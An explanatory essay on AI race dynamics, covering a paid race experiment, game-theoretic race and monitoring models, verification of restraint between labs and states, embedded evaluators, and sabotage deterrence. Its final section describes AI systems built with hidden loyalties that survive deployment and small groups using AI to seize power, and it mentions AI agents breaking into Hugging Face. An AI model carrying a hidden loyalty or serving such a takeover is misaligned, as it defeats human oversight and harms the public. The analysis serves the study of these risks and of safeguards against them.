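Turmoil usually slows a lab down. OpenAI lost weeks of training in 2026, and Google DeepMind lost several leaders of its Gemini work. A lab that has fallen behind may cut its safety work to catch up, or it may accept second place. Researchers have studied this choice with a laboratory game and several mathematical models, and their results differ on what a lab does as the gap grows.

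### An experiment with paid players

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 people through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research. Of these, 340 finished, and the main analysis covers 338. Each participant played a company racing one competitor for "technological supremacy".

In every round both players chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved them one step forward, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. Unsafe also paid more immediately. If both chose Safe, each earned 1 unit, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The main reward, 100 units (worth £2), went to whoever had taken the most steps by the end, and tied players split it. The race lasted at least five rounds and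 then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. Players could see each other's moves, earnings, risk and progress.

The winner might then suffer a setback that wiped out all their earnings from the race. The risk rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60%, for example, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in a third of the rounds faced a 20% risk. The same rule applied to tied players, but losers faced no risk.

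These rules made Unsafe tempting even in the 90% group. In a nine-round race against someone who always played Safe, a single Unsafe move won the whole prize instead of half, at a 10% risk of losing everything. After the first round, players chose Unsafe about 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and about 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. The researchers had predicted that players would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, but they were not. The researchers added the 10% group after the first results surprised them.

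Before the race, each player showed their attitude to risk by picking one of six gambles, ranging from a certain 28 units to a coin flip between 2 and 70. Players who picked riskier gambles were not detectably more likely to choose Unsafe.

The effect of being behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, each step a player was behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 34%. One step behind would raise a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe to about 57%. The result is barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.048), and only if the analysis adjusts for the player's first move. Without that adjustment, *p* = 0.113. After a player's own Unsafe move, the estimate reverses, with players who were ahead more likely to choose Unsafe again. This may be because Unsafe moves put people ahead, so habitual risk-takers tended to be in front.

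The rival's last move was a better predictor. Among players tied with their rival who had just chosen Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were about 83% higher if the rival had chosen Unsafe (*p* = 0.002). If labs behave similarly, a competitor that cuts safety tests while another lab is in turmoil may do more harm through the example it sets than through the lead it gains. However, Fernández Domingos and Han planned neither analysis before collecting the data, and they warn against treating the associations as causal.

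The rules also encouraged the player who was behind to be reckless. Losers faced no setback, so a player far behind had little to lose by choosing Unsafe. In reality, a lab in second place can still cause a disaster.

### A model in which labs trade safety for position

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. A team's score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

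A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When all capabilities are public, the leader chooses as much safety as it can without making it worthwhile for the runner-up to overtake. If the leader's advantage in capability is Δ, then

*s* = Δ / *e*,

up to a maximum of 1.

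Suppose two firms have an enmity of 0.5 and the leader is ahead by 0.2. The leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. To overtake, the runner-up would have to cut its safety below 0.2, so winning would be worth less than 0.2 to it. Losing is worth 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, so it has no reason to try. If the leader raised its safety to 0.6, the runner-up could win with a safety level just under 0.4. It would then overtake, because winning would be worth nearly 0.4 and losing only 0.3.

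In this model, a setback for the second-place lab lowers the risk of disaster, because the leader can be more cautious. If the lead grows from 0.2 to 0.4, the risk falls from 60% to 20%, and at 0.5 it disappears. But a setback for the leader shrinks its lead at first. A fall from 0.5 to 0.2 raises the risk from zero to 60%, and disaster is certain when the two labs are level. The risk falls again only as the rival pulls ahead. This matters for cases like the turmoil at OpenAI in November 2023, when most people thought OpenAI was ahead.

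Outsiders can also change the enmity. If aggressive recruiting widens the lead from 0.2 to 0.3 but raises enmity from 0.5 to 0.9, safety falls from 0.4 to 0.33. Sharing the prize has the opposite effect. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a promise by the winner to give part of its profits to good causes. If the winner pledges half, and the firms consider such donations 40% as bad as a disaster, the effective enmity in the original example falls from 0.5 to about 0.31 and the leader's safety rises from 0.4 to 0.64.

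### Why knowing rivals' capabilities can add to the danger

Armstrong and colleagues also found that teams take more risks when they know more about capabilities, including their own. The table applies their formulas to two teams whose capabilities are equally likely to be anywhere between zero and a maximum. When the maximum is high, skill matters more than cutting safety.

| What each team knows | Risk of disaster with enmity 1 and maximum capability 2 | Risk of disaster with enmity 0.5 and maximum capability 0.5 |
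|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 50% |
| Only its own | 33% | 78% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

A team that doesn't know any team's capability, including its own, expects an even chance of winning and gains little by cutting safety. A team that knows only its own capability cuts safety more the weaker it is. With two teams and an enmity of 1, a team whose capability drops from 1.2 to 0.8 cuts its safety from 0.6 to 0.4. But a weak team wins only if the other is even weaker, which limits the harm. When everyone's capability is public, a strong leader also takes risks if it sees a rival close behind. The second column of results is an exception, because there hiding rivals' capabilities is more dangerous than revealing them.

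Researchers who leave a troubled lab may tell their new employer how advanced its models are. In this model, that news would calm a leader if the lab is far behind and alarm it if the lab is close. Knowing a rival's capability is different from being able to check its conduct. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) finds that firms have more reason to break an agreed slowdown when their progress stays hidden for longer.

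### What the incentive to race consists of

Gan (2026) asks in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* why labs would race so fast when they share the danger. In the model, three identical labs each choose how much of their computing power to devote to making AI more capable, while safety research stays at 5%. The race runs from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If the labs devote half their computing power to capability research, the race takes 18 months, with a 75% probability of catastrophe. Gan took those two figures from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and treats them as a scenario.

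If all three labs took one month longer, the probability of catastrophe would fall to about 73%. In Gan's units, the extra month removes 8.3% of hazard, a running total of danger used to calculate that probability. Labs that still choose to race must have reasons to hurry that matter about as much to them as this reduction in hazard.

| Reason to hurry | How it works | Size, % a month |
|---|---|---|
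| Discounting | A lab prefers to earn its profits sooner | 0.25 |
| Hazard externality | A lab counts only a third of the danger that its speed creates for all three | 0.50 |
| Contest | A head start improves a lab's chance of winning the commercial prize | 7.5 |

The total is *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π, where *N* is the number of labs, *r* is the monthly discount rate, κ is the effect of a head start on the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. With three labs, *r* = 0.25%, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the first term is 0.75% and the second is 7.5%.

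The contest therefore makes up about 91% of the incentive, but this figure depends on an assumption by Gan, not on a measurement of real competition. Gan assumed that labs would spend half their computing power on capability research, then chose the value of κ that would make them do so. The 7.5% is what the other two reasons leave unexplained.

The contest's effect on the probability of catastrophe is also less clear than it appears from the table. A common rule for all three labs would cut the probability from 75% to 6%. If the prize stopped depending on speed, the probability would fall to 12%, which is 91% of that reduction. But if each lab first had to count all the danger from its own research, the probability would fall to 33%, and removing the contest would account for only the remaining 39% of the reduction. The contest's share depends on which force is removed first because the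 two multiply each other. Averaged over both orders, its share is 65%, or 44% if full-speed development carries a 25% risk of catastrophe instead of 75%.

### How a weakened lab responds as the gap widens

Two other papers model when developers stop racing. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint about states by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), a leader and a laggard each choose between racing and pausing. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), firms divide their resources between speed and safety.

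| Study | What changes as a developer falls behind | Turning point |
|---|---|---|
| Fernández Domingos and Han | It chooses Unsafe somewhat more often after a round in which both players chose Safe | None; players could not leave the race without forfeiting their pay |
| Armstrong and colleagues, all capabilities known | The leader becomes more careful | The lead equals the enmity, after which the leader takes no risks |
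| Armstrong and colleagues, only own capability known | It cuts safety further but is less likely to win | None at which it gives up |
| Roussel and colleagues | The leader may pause while the laggard keeps racing | The laggard also pauses if it considers a catastrophe costly enough; no single gap applies |
| Gan | Not modelled, since all labs are identical | None stated |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Their turning point does not concern a gap | A critical market size, above which firms race even though they expect success to leave them worse off |

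In Roussel and colleagues' model, the side that is behind keeps racing because nobody is sure how much capability the technology requires, so it still has a small chance of overtaking a cautious leader. A leader that slows down to be safe may therefore encourage a weaker rival to speed up. When the two sides are nearly even, both race unless they place great weight on avoiding a catastrophe.

Gan does not discuss a weakened lab, but the paper's formula for the prize incentive can be applied to one. With the paper's numbers, that incentive is strongest when the three labs are level. A lab a year behind two level rivals has about a 17% chance of winning the prize and gains about a sixth less from each month it saves. It therefore has less reason to hurry, but under this formula it never gives up.

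The result changes if the lab loses its existing business as well as time. The formula includes the value a lab keeps whether or not it wins the prize. If half of that value disappears, a lab level with its rivals gains about a third more from each month saved, because more of its future depends on the prize. Even a lab a year behind would then have a stronger incentive to hurry than before its troubles. Rivals that take a struggling lab's customers may therefore make it race harder, while setbacks to its research alone would make it race slightly less. This resembles gambling for survival, though the formula concerns the lab's value, not its chief executive's job.

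Forcing a lab out altogether lowers the risk in these models. In Gan's model, going from three labs to two cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 53%, while going from three to four raises it to 81%. Armstrong and colleagues also find that fewer teams are usually safer, except in some cases where each team knows only its own capability. But a failing lab rarely just disappears. If its researchers start two new companies that catch up with the others, the number of competitors goes up.

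A lab that stalls without closing has a smaller effect. When one of Gan's three labs almost stops its capability research, the other two cut the share of computing power they spend on such research only from 50% to 35%, and the probability of catastrophe falls to 57%. Of the scenarios in these models, this is the closest to a long pause like OpenAI's in 2026, although it assumes that the stalled lab never speeds up again.

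### How far the results apply to real labs

The stakes in the experiment were tiny. Players received £2 for taking part and could earn a bonus of at most £5, and a setback hurt nobody else. Each player also decided alone and within two minutes, whereas a lab's decisions pass through executives, safety staff and a board, and regulators may be able to stop a release. These people can restrain a lab that wants to catch up, but investors can push it to hurry.

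None of these studies models a change of leader. Each company or state is a single decision-maker with fixed aims, so the results cannot show whether an executive who expects to be dismissed would take more risks with the lab. It is also not established that developers who fall behind neglect safety. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a companion paper by Gan, assumes that the follower accumulates safety knowledge at half the leader's rate.

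Real labs also have choices that these models leave out, such as delaying a release. A lab that falls behind may have nothing worth rushing to release, and Google delayed its flagship Gemini in 2026 even though it was trying to catch up.

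## How restraint towards an unstable rival can be verified

A lab can promise not to exploit a competitor's troubles and then break the promise without anyone noticing. Verification has to show the unstable side whether outsiders are exploiting its weakness, and show outsiders whether the unstable side still controls its dangerous assets. Evidence that helps with one may not help with the other. When Bush took American bombers off alert in 1991, Moscow could see that a surprise attack had become harder, but Washington learned nothing about the safety of Soviet warheads.

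### What each side needs

| Need | For the unstable side to check outsiders | For outsiders to check the unstable side |
|---|---|---|
| An act that others can observe | Troops stay in their bases, or a competitor keeps to its published testing rules | Guards and inventories at weapons stores, or records of who has copied a model's weights |
| Detection before cheating pays | Warning of an attack or a rushed model while there is time to respond | Warning of a theft or an unauthorised training run before anyone uses the result |
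| A counterpart whose orders people obey | An outside government that can restrain its own agencies and allies | A leader who can really stop a launch or a training run |
| Checks that outlast a leader | Promises that the next government or chief executive would keep | Inspectors whose access does not depend on one official |

Few of the earlier cases met more than two of these needs. The nuclear cuts of 1991 and 1992 lacked inspections. On-site checks under Nunn-Lugar continued through several Russian governments, but they showed where American equipment was, not whether every warhead was safe. Instability mostly threatens the last two needs. For example, a satellite works equally well during a coup, but the official who agreed to what it would observe may have been arrested.

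AI labs can verify some kinds of restraint but not others. A lab in turmoil can easily tell whether competitors are hiring away its staff, because it can count its resignations and see where people go, but it cannot see whether a competitor has shortened its safety testing from eight weeks to three.

### Why a delay in detection makes cheating attractive

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, models two firms that can each change their speed of development at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed speed *g*, measured as a fraction of the firms' top speed. A disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible only when the more advanced firm goes beyond what safety research can handle.

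The paper looks for equilibria, meaning pairs of strategies in which neither firm would gain by changing its own. In the racing equilibrium, both firms always develop at top speed. In the pacing equilibrium, firms that are level at the safety limit advance only as fast as safety research does. Let α be the rate at which a firm's profit grows with its own capability, β the rate at which it shrinks with its rival's, and λ the danger of racing. If λ is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), firms cannot sustain pacing. If λ is above (1 − *g*)α, the racing equilibrium no longer exists. Between those values, either equilibrium is possible. Both firms would prefer pacing, but neither can bring it about just by slowing down.

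This assumes that each firm sees the other's progress immediately. In practice, labs develop models internally for some time before releasing them. If that lag is *L*, a firm can race in secret for time *L* before its rival finds out. The rival then races too, but because neither firm can exceed top speed, it stays *L*(1 − *g*) behind for as long as both firms survive.

The paper's own illustrative values are α = 2, β = 1, *g* = 0.5 and a discount rate *r* of 3. Suppose also that the danger is constant whenever a firm is beyond the safety limit. A firm that keeps pacing then earns 1/(*r* − *g*(α − β)) = 0.400, measured against its current rate of profit. A firm that cheats earns

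1/*a* − (1/*a* − 1/*b*)e^(−*aL*),

where *a* = *r* − α + β*g* + λ and *b* = *r* − α + β + λ.

| Lag before the rival finds out | Payoff from cheating, danger 0.7 | Payoff from cheating, danger 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.370 | 0.345 |
| 0.1 | 0.387 | 0.360 |
| 0.5 | 0.427 | 0.395 |
| 1 | 0.445 | 0.410 |

A firm gains more by cheating than the 0.400 it gets from pacing once the lag exceeds about 0.20 at the lower level of danger, or 0.61 at the higher one. The model's unit of time has no fixed length in months, so the two lags are useful only in comparison with each other. Firms that see more danger in racing can sustain an agreement with about three times the lag, because a firm that cheats risks being destroyed too.

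The paper suggests that outside evaluators working inside labs could shorten the lag. But it assumes that a model creates profit and danger only after release. Most of the agents that broke into Hugging Face ran an unreleased model, so hidden work can do harm before a competitor knows about it.

The penalty that sustains the agreement works poorly when a rival is unstable. In the intermediate range, each firm responds to any breach it detects by racing permanently. If a team in a leaderless lab started a large training run without permission, its competitors would punish the executives who had wanted to keep the agreement. A lab in turmoil therefore needs a quick and credible way to report its own breaches.

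### When a rival may be unable to stop

An earlier model allows for a rival that never stops. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) considers two firms that advance at the same speed until they stop, and each can stop only once. Advancing the technology creates the danger, so the danger ends when both have stopped. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by a definite point, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will notice and have no reason to go on.

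If news of a stop arrives late, a firm that stops first loses ground while the danger continues. With a long enough average delay, racing for ever becomes an equilibrium, though others in which both firms stop may also exist. In one version of the model, the delay is short enough to rule out endless racing when news arrives at a rate above

*r*α/(λ − α + β).

With *r* = 0.1, α = 0.5, λ = 1 and β = 0.25, that rate is 1/15, or an average delay of 15 units of time. This is surprisingly lenient, since a disaster occurs after an average of only one unit when firms race. If a firm stops, its rival has about a 6% chance of noticing before disaster strikes. The firm accepts those odds because stopping together is worth 10 to each firm, while racing is worth about 1.2.

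The formula also implies that labs with insecure leaders, which most need watching, need the fastest monitoring. The required speed of monitoring rises in proportion to *r*, the rate at which a firm discounts the future. A chief executive who expects to lose the job soon might discount the future five times as steeply. The longest tolerable delay would then fall from 15 units to 3.

Fudenberg and Koh then add a chance that the rival is a type that never stops. They call this type "crazy", but a firm whose engineers ignore the chief executive's order to stop would look the same from outside. Suppose each firm thinks there is about an 8% chance that the other is able to stop. If the average delay is more than about 2.3 units, two firms that can stop may do so together on an agreed date. If it is between 0.6 and 2.3, each would rather wait for proof that the other has stopped, so neither does.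 Stopping first is worthwhile only if the delay is below about 0.6. Better monitoring can therefore prevent a joint stop if it shortens the delay to less than 2.3 but not to below 0.6.

If the chance that the rival can stop is below about 5%, both firms race no matter how fast the monitoring is. This threshold is so low only because racing is so deadly in the example. If the danger were milder, the firms would need more confidence that the rival can stop. But in any version of this model, better information cannot make up for a rival's inability to carry out an agreement.

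### Computing power and whistleblowers

Training a frontier model takes data centres that satellites can photograph. The computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a more precise check in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). AI chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights being trained, and inspectors would examine a sample of chips and ask the owner to account for each snapshot. This could reassure a troubled lab that its competitors had not begun a large new training run while it was distracted.

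Watching chips would show much less about what the computers were for. Gan points out that labs use the same chips to serve customers, to make models more capable and to make them safer. A lab could keep its total use of computing power steady while moving chips from one purpose to another. Watching chips also does little to answer the outsiders' question. Running a trained model takes far fewer chips than training it, and a thief can store the weights without running them at all.

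Staff can see activity inside a lab that satellite images don't show. California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, forbids developers from punishing employees working on critical safety risks who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities, or to managers and colleagues able to investigate it. The law does not list outside evaluators or competitors as recipients of such reports, so it would not clearly protect the conversations with safety organisations over which two of OpenAI's dismissed researchers say they lost their jobs.

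An insider's report can be very strong evidence that something is wrong, but a lack of reports is weak evidence that all is well, because frightened employees also stay silent. Turmoil at a lab may also lead rival factions to make false or exaggerated reports to discredit each other.

### Evaluators inside the labs

Embedded evaluators come closest to answering both questions, because they can see a lab's internal models and talk to the people in charge of those models. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit such evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR, the non-profit that had investigated the Hugging Face breach, had begun work at Anthropic. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI followed with agreements on 16 November.

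| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Promised in September | Outside evaluators with access like an employee's | The same |
| Agreed by early December | METR, plus SecureBio and Accenture in more limited roles; early talks with Hugging Face and others | Four assessors, including METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire |
| Access given | Six METR staff with employee-like access | A first phase that Mowshowitz thinks falls short of the promise |

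Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's choice of assessors. But he suspects the company is retreating from Altman's stronger pledge, because it presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention the pledge.

METR staff at Anthropic have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report published by NDTV. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged documents or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can demand narrow redactions. METR can publicly dispute these redactions without revealing what they hide, so readers can learn that the two disagree even when the details stay secret.

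Other evaluators get less access. Anthropic is developing three levels, and evaluators at the lowest carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. SecureBio, which works on biological risks, is at that level and is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. NDTV adds that both labs had earlier sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared trade secrets would leak.

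Six people may also be too few. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says they "cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He points out that large banks have teams of resident examiners. Six people could spend most of their time reading internal reports. They might still notice a collapse of control, since a dispute over who runs the lab is hard to hide from people who work there, but they would be less likely to catch one engineer copying a file.

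For competing labs, the main gap in verification is that evaluators assess danger rather than speed. METR could report that a lab's models were safe even if the lab had doubled its pace of development while a rival was in trouble. METR now works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so in principle it could tell each whether the other was keeping a promise of restraint, without revealing any secrets. But American competition law might prohibit even this if one lab's result would hold back another's product.

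No one has tested these arrangements against a change of leader either. The labs chose their evaluators and the terms, and a new chief executive could decline to renew the arrangements. OpenAI has dismissed Korbak, its main technical contact for METR, which shows how much an outsider's access can depend on one employee.

### What the White House accord adds

The accord of 29 September extends outside checks to six companies: Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. According to Gan, each company is to have four layers of checks: internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, an internal team to make sure those controls work, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee the results.

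The board committee could matter most in a crisis, because the auditor would still have somebody to report to if a chief executive left suddenly. But OpenAI's directors had far more formal power in 2023 than this committee would need, and most of them lost their seats because they used it.

The accord is voluntary and sets no penalties. It does not require companies to publish audit results, so a competitor may learn nothing from them. It also places no limit on the speed of development, so in Gan's model the incentive to race stays as strong as before. In an invented scenario, if audits led every lab to raise the share of computing power it spends on safety from 5% to 25%, the labs would respond by racing harder, and the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%. If the labs also shared a limit on speed, the probability would be 4%. The scenario illustrates how an audit can improve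 safety without reassuring anyone about the race.

Jensen Huang's successor at Nvidia will inherit a promise that no court can enforce.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

Unlike labs in the same country, the United States and China share no courts or regulators. In September the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on risks and benefits. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which match closely except that the White House wrote "super intelligence" where Beijing wrote "AI".

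Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said either side should be able to promptly warn the other of a serious incident involving its models. Yet on 17 November, a day before Trump and Xi Jinping were due to meet in Shenzhen, the public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asks whether the text defines an "incident", which could mean a stolen model, a break-in by AI agents or a market crash.

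After the summit, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks included this. An unwritten understanding between two leaders is about the least likely kind of agreement to survive the loss of either one. This one is also almost impossible to check, because an outsider cannot see whether an officer weighed a machine's recommendation or simply approved it.

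The channel could still be useful. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted by The Straits Times, asks how either government would convince the other that it was not attacking if AI agents got into sensitive infrastructure. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face would look much like an American operation if it happened at a Chinese power company. An American official could call within an hour to deny an attack, but the denial would be easy to make even if it were false, and it would have the same weaknesses as the CIA's message after the Wagner mutiny. The official could make it more convincing by handing over the agents' records and shutting the agents down while Chinese engineers watched the intrusion stop.

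### Turmoil in a state with a leading AI project

The hardest case would be a power struggle in a country with one of the world's most advanced AI projects. Suppose its leader dies and two factions claim the government. One holds the capital and the foreign ministry, and the other the main data centres.

Foreign governments would first want to know whether anyone still controlled the weights. Most of the verification tools would not help them find out. Foreign evaluators would probably never have had access to a state project, and a local engineer who contacted another government would risk a charge of treason. The incident channel would reach only one faction, perhaps one that did not control the computers. Satellites could still show whether a data centre was running, but not whether someone had already copied the weights, so even a visible shutdown would prove only that one large site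 had stopped.

Governments could prepare for some of this in advance by agreeing on what each would do to show that a project had paused, such as cutting the power to named buildings. They could also agree on technical staff who would stay in contact with each other whoever was in charge. During the crisis, they could contact both factions, as Bush contacted both Gorbachev and Yeltsin in 1991, though each faction might resent the recognition of the other.

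A foreign government can show the factions restraint by leaving its forces where they are and its chip export rules unchanged, which are both easy to see, but it cannot easily show that its hackers are holding back. It will also be tempted to break into the project's networks to find out whether the weights are safe, and the same break-in could prepare the way for sabotage. An engineer who discovered it could not tell which was intended.

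### Deterrence by sabotage

Some strategists would base stability on that threat of sabotage. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, calls this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. If one state tried to achieve dominance through AI, its rivals would disable the project. They might start with covert cyberattacks on a training run and go as far as bombing data centres. Each state would expect this and so would not try. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the idea that nuclear powers do not attack each other because neither would survive the retaliation.

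Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is attractive for dealing with an unstable rival because it does not depend on promises. Foreign governments would need to know which data centre to disable, but not who was in charge. Data centres are large, fragile and hard to move, so the threat to disable them is fairly credible.

Deterrence depends on knowing when a rival's project has become dangerous. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argues that states cannot observe one another's progress well enough to tell. The number of chips a lab has is a poor guide to its progress if a better method lets it do more with fewer. A state may therefore miss a real breakthrough, or attack a project that was not close to one.

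Some invented figures show how turmoil adds to the second danger. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a faction is about to achieve a decisive advantage. Suppose also that alarming signs, such as sudden secrecy and heavy use of computers, would appear in 80% of such cases but also in 20% of harmless ones. If the signs appear, the chance of a real bid for dominance is about 17%, so a government that struck on that evidence would be wrong about five times out of six. Turmoil would make harmless secrecy more common, which would raise the error rate further.

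MAIM also differs from nuclear deterrence in what triggers the attack. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after it has been hit, which is hard to mistake, whereas under MAIM a state strikes first, based on a forecast. Schelling's condition is that the target must believe stopping would save it, which requires that its rivals be able to see that it has stopped. A faction that expects to be attacked even if it stops may move its work to hidden sites, where rivals would find it harder to monitor.

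Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at the RAND Corporation, prefers mutual restraint, in which each side limits how far it pursues a decisive advantage if the other does the same. This gives a frightened government something to gain by holding back, which a threat alone does not. But it needs at least as much verification as a threat does, and a government in turmoil may be unable to keep to its own limits. Restraint can also depend partly on a threat. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, it survives partly because each firm knows that cheating would start a race, though that penalty is much milder than having a data centre bombed.

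### A faction with its own AI

So far, outsiders have asked whether anybody is in control, but there can also be a danger when somebody is. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes how a small group might no longer need the consent of soldiers and officials if AI systems could do their work. Anyone seizing power has always needed many people to cooperate. The Soviet coup of August 1991, for example, collapsed when troops in Moscow would not attack.

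Davidson and his colleagues identify several ways a person or small group could use AI to seize power. A head of state or chief executive could order AI systems built to obey him personally. Developers could give a system a hidden loyalty, which it would keep after the army or the civil service had adopted it. Or a few people could keep the most capable systems for themselves and use them to plan, hack and persuade. A succession struggle would give people more reason to try any of these, since the losers might expect prison.

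Outsiders would need to know whom the AI systems obey and who can overrule that person, because a project could have excellent guards, complete records and no missing model weights, and those who run it could still use it for a coup. The safeguards that Davidson and his colleagues recommend include testing for hidden loyalties and giving several institutions access to the best systems, so that no group has sole access. A government would have to adopt these before a crisis, because a faction that already had sole control would have little reason to share it.

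Foreign help could also do harm. American money for fences and guards made Soviet warheads safer, whichever government held them. Similar help for an AI project during a power struggle might protect a weapon that one side was about to use against the other.
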